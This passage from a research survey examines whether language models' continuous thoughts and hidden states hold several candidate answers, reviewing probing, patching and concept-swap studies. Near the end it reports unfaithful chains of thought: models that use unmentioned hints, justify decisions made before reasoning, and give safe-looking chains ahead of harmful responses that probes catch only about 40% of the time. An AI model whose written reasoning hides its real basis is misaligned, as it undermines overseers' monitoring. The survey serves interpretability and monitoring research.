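Coconut and CODI models are usually trained on one written solution per problem. If their continuous thoughts could hold several paths, we might expect training on several valid solutions per problem to help. Kim and colleagues (October 2026) report that Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka found no such benefit for either method in controlled experiments.

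Their own results with CODI were mixed. They trained a GPT-2 version on several correct solutions per problem and allowed it up to 512 attempts at each test question. The average share of questions with at least one correct answer went from 52.3% to 52.0% on three arithmetic benchmarks, and rose from 28.4% to 37.0% on three harder maths benchmarks. The extra solutions made the model's answers to hard questions more varied, but accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 29.0% to 27.4% on the arithmetic benchmarks and from 3.8% to 3.5% on the harder ones.

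Other researchers have tried to train for superposition directly. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) as claiming to achieve it in large language models, but they did not test its method. SuperThoughts (June 2026) also mixes tokens but does not aim for superposition. It merges consecutive tokens of one reasoning chain, so its vectors combine parts of a single path.

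Kim and colleagues call their own method, which samples a complete sequence of vectors for each attempt, rationale distribution distillation. To train it, they divide each written solution into six chunks and average the token embeddings in each chunk. The model then learns to generate such six-vector sequences from random noise. The goal is to match

p(answer | question) = Σ_r p(r | question) · p(answer | r, question),

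where r is a complete written solution. This is marginalising over solutions, and the method approximates it across many samples.

To give the model more examples, Kim and colleagues also averaged the vector sequences of two correct solutions to the same question. They first tested whether GPT-2 could use such blends by averaging the token embeddings of two equally long written solutions. In 10,000 tests, the model answered correctly 99.99% of the time, compared with 44.33% when the second solution belonged to another question. A model can therefore work from a blend of two reasoning paths, but since both paths ended in the same answer, it could have used only one of them.

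With GPT-2, the method's answers matched the distribution from written reasoning more closely than those of the other continuous methods. It also solved more problems in 512 attempts than Coconut or CODI on all six benchmarks. On a single attempt, it scored 40.5% on GSM8K, while CODI scored 37.9% and written reasoning scored 47.5%. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored only 21.2% on a single attempt, compared with 55.3% for written reasoning.

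Sampling a new line of reasoning for each answer mattered very little. When Kim and colleagues used the same sampled vectors for all 512 answers to a question, the share of problems solved fell only from 54.7% to 54.0% on the arithmetic benchmarks and from 39.8% to 38.5% on the harder ones. Nearly all the variety came from sampling different answers after the same reasoning. Similarly, CODI used the same six thoughts every time and solved 37.9% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 76.3% in 512 attempts.

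One fixed set of continuous thoughts can therefore leave many final answers possible, which plain Soft Thinking failed to do in the same study. This is compatible with superposition, but uncertainty in the model's arithmetic would produce the same result. Even an answer with a 1% probability has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 512 attempts. To show that the variety comes from several intermediate answers, a study would have to find those answers in the thoughts and show that removing one also removes the final answers that depend on it.

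## Does a model that writes out its reasoning keep track of answers it has not written?

A written chain of thought shows only one of the paths a model could have taken. To estimate where other paths would have led, researchers stop the chain partway, let the model finish it many times, and count how often each final answer appears. These frequencies approximate the model's answer distribution at that point. It is harder to find out whether the model's hidden states represent this distribution, including the answers that never appear in the text.

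### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used this approach to test whether a single token could change GPT-3.5's final answer. They started with one chain per question. At each position t, they tried up to ten possible next tokens w, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations for each. They then calculated

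o_t = Σ_w p(w | earlier text) · o_{t,w},

where o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after token w. If o_t changes abruptly at some position, the token there is a forking token.

In one example, the model had to identify an actress. Until token 34, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. The model then named Mia Sara as the actress born on 19 June 1972, although she was born in 1967, and the probability concentrated on Mia Sara. Someone who read only the finished chain would see a confident mistake and no sign that the correct answer had earlier been the most likely.

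Both names were likely next tokens at that point, so the final hidden state contained both candidates. As in the birthplace example, this doesn't show whether any earlier state contained both.

Other forks occurred at less obvious tokens. In one maths problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". Across seven tasks, the share of chains with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for a simple coin-flipping puzzle to 63% for a task that asked for the last letters of four names.

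Some of these changes could be artifacts of the method. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, but likely continuations already appear more often in a sample, so this counts their probability twice. Because long texts can differ in probability by orders of magnitude, a few continuations could dominate an estimate and make it jump. *Forking Fast* (2026), which develops a version of the method that needs less computation, provides some evidence that not all the changes are artifacts. With a large number of samples, the distribution became smooth at almost every position, but the sharp changes at forking points remained.

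### Measuring a whole trajectory

In September 2026, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, proposed several measures of how the distribution changes along a chain. Let p_k(a) be the probability of answer a at cut k. The effective number of answers is

S_k = exp(H(p_k)), where H(p_k) = −Σ_a p_k(a) log p_k(a)

is the entropy. Two equally likely answers give 2, and a single certain answer gives 1. A switch occurs whenever the leading answer changes from one cut to the next. Movement is the total amount of probability that shifts between answers along the chain:

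V = Σ_k ½ Σ_a |p_{k+1}(a) − p_k(a)|.

The model commits to an answer at the earliest cut from which that answer's probability stays at or above τ until the end. The study set τ to 0.8.

Suppose two chains answer the question about a writer's currency in three steps, with these probabilities after each step.

| After step | Chain 1, franc / peso | Chain 2, franc / peso | Entropy of each | Effective answers in each |
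|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.38 |

The two chains have the same entropy at every step and the same final answer. In chain 1, "franc" leads throughout, so there are no switches, and the movement is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. In chain 2, "peso" leads for the first two steps and then "franc" takes over, so there is one switch, and the movement is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. Both chains commit at step 3, because the initial 0.80 for "franc" in chain 1 doesn't last. If "peso" is correct, the right answer led only in chain 2, before the switch.

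Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied these measures to sixteen open-weight models with up to 34 billion parameters, on three sets of maths problems and one of science questions. They generated one chain per question, cut it every 16 tokens and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. Some chains for the same question had similar entropy profiles but different leading answers. The effective number of answers varied more between chains from the same model on the same task (a standard deviation of 1.09) than between models (0.53).

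The most accurate combinations of model and task had fewer effective answers, fewer switches and earlier commitment than average. However, 16 continuations give a noisy estimate of the answers' probabilities. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5 at two successive cuts, the leading answer will appear to change 64% of the time (counting a tie as a separate outcome), and the apparent movement will average 0.14, even though the probabilities have not changed. A more uncertain model will therefore show more switches whether or not its reasoning changes direction.

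Small samples also give entropy estimates that are too low on average, because they miss rare answers. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) corrects for this by adding (K − 1)/(2N) to the estimate, where K is the number of different answers found and N is the number of continuations. With five different answers among 16 continuations, the correction is 0.125.

Uncertainty about the next token is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines one very long chain of thought from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think on a geometry problem. Six of ten tokens selected for their high entropy were in a part of the chain where all sampled continuations gave the correct answer, so the model's uncertainty there was only about wording. A probe on the model's hidden states selected ten places in the first 26% of the chain, where the model repeatedly made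 and corrected mistakes and its chance of answering correctly varied between 0.62 and 1.00.

### What the model would do and what it represents

The answer distribution at a cut gives each answer the total probability of all the continuations that end in it. As in the earlier example of 1,000 sampled chains, no single run has to compute this distribution or represent the answers in it.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, report that Llama 3.1 8B solves 84.6% of the GSM8K school maths problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. If we sampled continuations before the first word of reasoning, the correct answer would have a high probability for most problems. But the model usually can't give that answer at this point, so that probability mostly reflects how well it will reason later.

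Researchers can instead stop a model partway through its reasoning and have it answer immediately. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) did this with two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. After the first step, the models could give fewer than 5% of the answers they eventually got right, and accuracy rose gradually with more steps. This method shows what a model can answer from the text so far, but not which other candidates its hidden states contain.

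### Predicting the answer distribution from hidden states

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for the distribution in a model's hidden states. They estimated it at each token with Bigelow and colleagues' method, then trained linear probes to predict it from the hidden state at that token. They used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and ten multiple-choice maths problems.

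The error is measured as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. At layer 8, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for giving every answer the same probability. A probe that predicted 72% and 28% for two equally likely answers would also have an error of 0.11.

Much of this information is available in the text, since a chain whose latest word is "loss" will probably not end in "3% profit". Zur and colleagues therefore passed the same text through another model, Gemma 2 2B, and used its hidden states to predict Llama's answers. The error was 0.19, compared with 0.11 using Llama's hidden states. Gemma's states can reflect the text but not Llama's processing of it, so this difference is evidence that Llama's states contain additional information about its future answers.

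That evidence is modest. Gemma 2 2B is the smaller model, so its hidden states may encode the text less well. Zur and colleagues also tested the probes on held-out token positions rather than on new questions. The answer distribution often stays nearly constant between forks, so a probe can do well by matching a token to a nearby one in its training data.

A second experiment tested whether the model was easier to steer while its answer was uncertain. To steer it, the researchers averaged the hidden states over 500 reasoning chains that ended in a chosen answer, subtracted the average over 500 chains that ended in other answers, and added the difference to the model's hidden states from a given token onwards. They then measured the share of ten continuations that ended in the chosen answer and subtracted that answer's original probability.

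In one problem, a shopkeeper sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75, which is a 3% profit. Steering the model towards this answer worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss", and almost never worked after that. Across the tokens of this chain, the success of steering correlated with the original probability of "3% profit" at 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

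Zur and colleagues conclude that models "implicitly represent the space of possible paths", but the steering result could occur even if the model had never represented the other answer. Once "loss" is in the text, any continuation that ends in a profit has to contradict it, which would by itself make steering harder. The study also tried steering on only four problems.

### How far ahead hidden states look

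In a larger study, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (February 2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues found little foresight. They trained a small network called Tele-Lens to take a hidden state and predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the reasoning chain. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on those tasks.

One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. After the models counted the second-to-last digit, the lens gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The whole list was in the question, so a model that looked one digit ahead would have had the answer a step earlier.

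The two kinds of distribution differ clearly on this task. If a model counts reliably, sampling continuations from the middle of the chain will give the correct answer a probability near 1. The lens, however, detects no preference for either answer in the hidden state. The value of 0.51 doesn't show whether the state represents both answers equally or contains neither.

On questions that depended on general knowledge, by contrast, the final answer was partly readable within the first few tokens of the chain, but the lens predicted it less accurately than the model did when answering without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a coarse gist rather than a plan. Except in tasks where the text followed a fixed pattern, the lens's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only when it was one or two tokens ahead.

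These results don't contradict those of Zur and colleagues, because a hidden state can reflect which of four multiple-choice answers are likely given the text so far without containing the steps that lead to any of them. Neither study shows that a model works out several complete reasoning paths in advance.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between tasks in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes could read the final answer long before another language model could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on the recall questions and up to 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. The models backtracked almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading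 shifted a lot, which suggests that backtracking usually reflects real internal uncertainty.

### Right answers from chains that went wrong

When a model's written reasoning ends in the wrong answer, its hidden states might still contain the right one. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested this on 1,319 GSM8K problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied the hidden state at one token of the written reasoning into the last position of a second prompt, which contained the same problem and an instruction to give only the final answer. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning at about half the layers.

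At least one of these patches produced the correct answer for 99.5% of problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. For Llama, this included 205 of the 211 problems that its own chains had gotten wrong. But a 180-token chain allows nearly 3,000 patches. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right number by luck, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time.

The researchers ran a control on 100 problems, using about 65,000 patches that had already succeeded. When they replaced the copied states with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still produced the correct answer, so the content of the copied states matters. But random vectors succeeded about 135 times per problem on average, so a test that requires only one success among thousands of attempts can't establish much.

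The model's responses after a patch are more informative. The table shows how often Llama's answers were correct for each form of response.

| Response after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| Final answer alone | 10.8% |

When the model gave only a final answer, it was correct about as rarely as without any patch (8.7%). Most of the successful patches made it reason again, despite the instruction not to. For example, one chain about a renovated house had wrongly arrived at a profit of $120,000. A state copied from the word "increases" led the model to write that the house was now worth $200,000 and that the profit was therefore the correct $70,000.

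Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked best. When the model had enough room to write, a single choice of position and layer recovered up to 80% of answers, close to the 84.6% that Llama achieves with ordinary written reasoning. This suggests that many patches switch the model back to step-by-step reasoning, and that the second attempt avoids the original mistake. Copying states from a different problem's chain would test this, because those states could prompt the model to reason but couldn't supply the answer.

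A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, covers 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the hidden states that gave the correct answer when patched in and subtracted half the average of those that failed. They rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning, and responses averaged 19 tokens instead of 197.

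However, the researchers needed the correct answer to sort the states into the two groups. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", the successful states are the ones that make the model output "true", so their average unsurprisingly does too. Rotating towards the failed states reduced Llama's accuracy to 9%, which suggests that the same chain can also supply directions for wrong answers. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. Training a network to predict the direction from the prompt didn't improve accuracy either. These experiments show that states from one chain can push a model towards different answers, but not that the model had already identified the right one.

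### When intermediate answers appear

Multi-step arithmetic allows a more direct search for intermediate answers. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" along with three worked examples. The model had to write that B is 5, then that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe to read each variable's value at each token position and layer. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 others, none of whose sums had appeared in training.

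In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for B was 50.5% accurate while the model read the problem and 100% accurate once the model was writing its reasoning. For A, which depends on B, accuracy was 17.9% before the reasoning began and passed 90% only in the last part of the reasoning. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers then replaced hidden states with those from a different problem. Replacing them at "B = 2 + 3" in the written reasoning changed the value that Qwen2.5-7B gave for B. Replacing them at the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect, although a probe could partly read B there. This is another case in which a probe finds a value that the model barely uses. Some other model families relied weakly on the states in the problem statement.

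Some problems also contained a variable C that the answer didn't require. Probes never read its value with more than 44% accuracy, and accuracy was lower during the reasoning than before it. The models evidently didn't compute every result they could. But the worked examples showed that C was unnecessary, and models might compute more when it isn't clear which results they will need.

When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had often shown the correct value a few tokens earlier. Kudo and colleagues report only the probe's top choice, so it is unclear whether the model represented both values at once or the wrong one replaced the correct one.

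### Could the probe be reading something else?

A probe can predict an answer distribution without detecting any of the answers in it. Suppose a model's answers are usually split on hard questions and unanimous on easy ones. A probe that detects only difficulty could then predict the entropy of the answers quite well. A probe can even infer which answers are likely from the topic, as in the earlier example of a probe that inferred a writer's birthplace from the language the writer used. In a simple case of this problem, Xu and colleagues found that hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning well on a digit-counting task, but only because longer lists need longer reasoning.

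This explanation is unlikely to apply to Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems. The problems at a given level all have the same form and their numbers vary at random, so topic and difficulty give almost no information about whether B is 5 or 7. Zur and colleagues used probes to track the distribution through individual chains. The question stays the same within a chain, so its topic and difficulty can't explain why the prediction changes from one token to the next, but the position in the chain and the words already written can.

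A baseline that uses only the text helps to separate these possibilities. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can either act or abstain, and scores its probes from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of the two decisions. The text-only baseline scored 0.631. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes of the hidden states scored 0.64 to 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. At the end they scored 0.976. Without the baseline, the earlier scores could have been mistaken for weak evidence that the hidden states already encoded the decision. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe at the end of the reasoning may be detecting an explanation that the model has just written.

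The answer distribution needs a similar check. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* lets a different model continue the chain. If the second model's answers split in the same proportions as the original model's, the question and the text may explain the split.

The most useful test would compare several chains of reasoning for the same question, which would hold difficulty and topic constant. Researchers could stop the chains at points where the most likely answer and its probability are the same but the second most likely answer differs, then check whether the hidden state predicts that second answer. Another model's hidden states on the same text could provide a baseline for how well the text alone predicts it. None of the studies described here ran this test.

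### The written chain as a record

A chain of thought leaves out parts of a model's reasoning, including how close the model came to a different answer. A finished chain is a single sample, and its confident wording reveals little about the answers other samples would reach. Finding those answers can take a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse each chain in detail. Sampling a few continuations from the beginning and from one or two later points would take much less, and would often be enough to reveal another likely answer.

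The chain can also omit information in the model's hidden states. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer and analyzed only chains that never mentioned the hint. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could identify the hinted answer, even when the model chose a different one. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can retain an answer it hasn't written. However, the hinted answer came from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that models also retain alternatives they have worked out themselves.

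A model can also make a decision before it writes its reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states to predict whether it would call an external tool before its reasoning began, in some cases before it had produced any tokens. Steering those states reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the text that followed often justified the new decision. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, by contrast, the models needed the written steps to reach the answer. Written reasoning is therefore a better record of a calculation than of a choice the model can make without writing anything.

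Probes fill only some of these gaps. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven reasoning models and found that in 3% to 12% of cases, the chain of thought looked safe but the response was harmful. Probe readings from single tokens were unreliable because the predicted probability of harm changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Combining the hidden states of many tokens worked much better overall. Even so, when set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses, the probes caught only about 40% of the harmful responses that followed a safe-looking chain.

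## Do the candidates that were not chosen change the final answer?

A hidden state can contain several candidates even if the model computes its final answer from only one of them. To find out whether the others affect that answer, an experimenter has to change a runner-up, leave the leading candidate alone, and see whether the output changes. If replacing the leading candidate changes the final answer, then the model uses its intermediate answer, but this would happen whether the model commits to one candidate or marginalises over all of them.

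### The runner-up test

In the earlier currency example, a model that marginalised produced "peso" and a model that committed produced "franc". Suppose an experimenter moves 0.20 of the probability from country B to a new country, D, which uses the franc.

| Country | Currency | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | franc | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | peso | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| C | peso | 0.25 | 0.25 |
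| D | franc | 0 | 0.20 |

Country A is the most likely candidate both times, so a model that commits to the top candidate answers "franc" both times. In a model that marginalises over the candidates, the probability of "franc" rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the answer switches from "peso" to "franc". Since A's probability hasn't changed, the switch must come from the other candidates.

The experimenter should record probabilities as well as the top answer. A model that keeps only its two most likely countries also answers "franc" both times, but its probability for "franc" rises from 0.53 to 0.62. Probabilities can also distinguish marginalising from the geometric averaging that Backour described. If each country makes its own currency 99% likely, geometric averaging switches the top answer just as marginalising does, but it raises the probability of "franc" from 0.29 to 0.71.

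The test also needs a control edit that should have no effect. Moving 0.10 from B to C leaves A in the lead and doesn't change the total for either currency. If "franc" becomes more or less likely anyway, the edit has disturbed something else.

Another risk is that the model will simply output the name of the country the experimenter added. *Back Attention* (2025) compared three possible outputs on 568 two-step questions. The correct final answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, but the intermediate answer ranked highest in 42.4%. An experimenter who adds country D should therefore check that the model becomes more likely to output "franc", not just that its output changes.

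### Early interventions on intermediate answers

The first interventions on two-step questions tested whether the model used the correct intermediate answer at all. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) erased that answer from the last hidden state. They read the state with the logit lens, lowered the logits of the answer's tokens to the minimum in the vocabulary, and calculated a new hidden state that would keep all other logits as close as possible to their original values. Doing this between layers 15 and 20 made the correct final answer less likely in Llama 2 7B and OpenAlpaca 3B. Erasing the same number of random tokens had almost no effect.

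This is nearly the reverse of the runner-up test, because it removes the leader and tries to hold every runner-up fixed. It could have shown whether a runner-up then determines the final answer, but the researchers measured only the probability of the correct final answer, not whether answers that follow from other candidates became more likely.

They also repaired some failures. When they asked for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, Llama 2 answered "France", although the creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. They edited the weights of one attention layer so that it would produce the same output as when the question named Poe directly. After such repairs, the share of reworded questions on which the model preferred the correct answer to its original mistake rose from 35.7% to 52.9%.

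Biran and colleagues proposed that models sometimes find the intermediate answer too late to use it. To test this, they used back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that it passes through some of the layers a second time. This produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the queries that models had previously failed, depending on the model and position. They counted a query as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so these figures are upper limits on what one could achieve by choosing the layers in advance. The results still support their explanation, but back-patching moves the entire hidden state, including the leading candidate and any others, so it can't show whether the other candidates affect the final answer.

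### Swapping one intermediate answer for another

The most thorough interventions so far are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues took the J-lens vectors of two tokens, v_s for the original concept and v_t for its replacement, and found the amounts c_s and c_t of each that best fit the hidden state h. They then exchanged the two amounts:

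h′ = h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t.

The swap changes a state with 5 units of "spider" and none of "ant" into one with 5 units of "ant" and none of "spider". Any part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The researchers made the swap at every token position.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered "8", but it answered "6" after a swap from "spider" to "ant". Over 50 two-step prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the answer that matched the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

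These swaps might work only because the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", so that exchanging spiders for ants also exchanges some "8" for "6". In that case, swapping the final answers directly should work at the same depth as swapping the intermediate ones. Instead, swaps of the intermediate answer took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent.

The earlier arithmetic example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, shows the same thing more clearly. Its intermediate results are 21 and 42. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped 42 for 63, Sonnet 4.5's top prediction became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model must have put the new number through the remaining steps, because a vector that simply contained an answer would have pushed the model towards the same answer both times.

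The same replacement can also change the answers to several different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a swap from "France" to "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

### Which part of the representation matters

J-lens vectors account for only a small part of a hidden state, so the model could be using something the lens doesn't show. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate answer without the lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate answers. They split the result into a part that up to 25 J-lens vectors could express and a remainder.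 The first part, which corresponds to words the model could say, typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance.

Swapping only the lens-visible part redirected the answer in 61% of trials over 90 prompts, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28%. This smaller effect also seemed to depend on the lens-visible part, because later layers could use the remainder to rebuild the concept in a form visible to the lens. Holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values prevented this and reduced the rate to 6%. The lens therefore seems a reasonable tool for changing intermediate answers as well as reading them.

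In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed much of the lens-visible content at once. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the hidden state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the removal affected Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to carry them internally. This is plausible, but the experiment removed leading and lower-ranked candidates together, so it can't show which of them the direct answers needed.

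### Why the swaps do not test the runners-up

Questions like the one about spiders have one clear intermediate answer, so the swap makes a dominant concept nearly absent and its nearly absent replacement dominant. Once the model represents an ant and no spider, it should answer "6" whether it commits or marginalises. When the researchers swapped items that Claude had silently chosen, such as a sport, they even excluded replacements that were already among the model's ten most likely outputs.

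The same method could replace a runner-up. Suppose a hidden state contains 5 units of country A's vector, 3 of B's, 2 of C's and none of D's. Swapping A with D changes the leader, as in the published experiments. Swapping B with D would replace only a runner-up and leave A at 5. The experimenter would still have to check that A's lens score hasn't changed, because the vectors overlap. For example, if A's vector has a dot product of 0.8 with B's and 0.6 with D's, replacing 3 units of B with 3 of D lowers A's score by 0.6.

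A failed runner-up swap would be hard to interpret. In a test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, Gurnee and colleagues redirected the answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between number words in none. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens. Runners-up are by definition weaker than leaders, so a swap might fail because the lens vector doesn't match the model's own representation, even if the model does use the runner-up. It would help to show first that the same vector works when its country is the leader.

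Edits can also change an answer without producing the intended one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) edited concepts in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. With a picture of the Canadian flag, one edit to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". But when an edit changed Denmark to Jamaica in a question about an airport code, the answer went from "CPH" to "SIN", the code for Singapore, instead of Jamaica's "KIN". Editing the second concept in the chain as well as the first gave better control.

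One good demonstration shows that a concept the model doesn't name can affect what it says. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, and asked for a country that the sentence was not describing. Removing the vector for the implied country (here, "France") in the earlier of the layers where the lens works made the model about five times as likely to give that country by mistake, averaged over 63 such items. The same removal barely affected its ability to name the implied country when asked to. However, the instruction to avoid the implied country makes that country relevant to the answer. A question about the currency of a writer's country doesn't mention the second and third most likely countries, so they might not affect the answer.

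### Two possible rhymes

Poetry provides the closest case to a test of rival candidates. In the couplet mentioned earlier, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku normally chose "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They could also change the last word by suppressing the planned word and activating another at the line break, but the same edit had no effect at other positions.

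"Habit" was evidently an alternative the model could use. But suppressing "rabbit" removes the top candidate, and a model could then use "habit" without having combined the two. It might keep a ranked list and take the next word, or it might go back to "grab it" and find another rhyme. Since a line ends in only one word, the model doesn't need to calculate anything from both rhymes at that point.

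It could still use both to choose the words that come before the rhyme. Suppose the model gives "rabbit" a weight of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3. Suppose also that the word "like" has a probability of 0.6 at some point in a line that will end in "rabbit" and 0.1 in a line that will end in "habit". A model that combines the two gives "like" a probability of

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

If the experimenter removes only "habit", the probability of "like" rises to 0.60. A model that had already settled on "rabbit" would give "like" a probability of 0.60 whether or not "habit" was removed. Suppressing the rhyme that was not chosen would therefore be more informative than suppressing the one that was.

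A planned rhyme can affect the words before it. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the planned "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a simpler method in *What's the plan?*. Steering a model at the end of one line changed the next line's rhyme and the words leading up to it.

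Not every model seems to rely on such plans. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Linear probes at the line break could decode information about the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers patched hidden states between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. The steering results may differ because a strong enough intervention at the line break could influence the rhyme even in a model that normally chooses it later. If so, a runner-up test on rhymes should begin with a model known to plan at the line break.

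### The nearest experiments to a runner-up test

The most important test here is to change only a runner-up intermediate answer and see whether the final answer changes. No study appears to have done this for factual questions in a large pretrained model, so there is no success rate to report.

The best evidence for a weighted computation comes from small networks trained on synthetic data. When Emneby and colleagues changed the belief in their transformer trained on Mess3, the process with three unseen states, its predictions shifted mostly as Bayes' rule requires. If the model used only the most likely state, its predictions would shift only when a different state became the most likely.

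The same process would allow a clean test of whether the runner-up affects the output. In the version described earlier, a belief of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in states 1, 2 and 3 gives token B a probability of 0.348. Swapping the last two values leaves state 1 in the lead but lowers B's probability to 0.282. A model that kept only state 1 would give B a probability of 0.26 in both cases. But even a clear result would apply only to that network.

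Experiments on larger reasoning systems have changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the unchosen candidates. Removing continuous thoughts takes away everything in them, and steering at uncertain tokens pushes the whole hidden state towards one final answer. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) observes that during continuous reasoning, new intermediate candidates mostly appear in the earlier steps and final answers dominate later on. Even when the correct answer has the most support, later steps continue to shift support among the other candidates, sometimes enough for one of them to overtake it.

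A candidate that is behind at one step can therefore become the answer at a later one. The model may have used the earlier, weaker version of that candidate, or it may have worked out the wrong answer again from the question. Removing the candidate while it is still behind, and checking whether it still becomes the answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

Liu and colleagues describe a problem that could affect any of these interventions. In their model of multi-step answering, the final prediction depends on how much weight each of several routes gets, and disturbing the input can change those weights. For example, editing country B might make the model rely less on countries and more on a direct association between the writer and the franc. "Franc" would then become more likely even though the model had never combined the countries. To limit such effects, they ran the model normally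 and inserted disturbed hidden states only at the places they wanted to study. The control edit from B to C would also help, because it disturbs the same country without changing the total for either currency.

### Combining alternatives by voting

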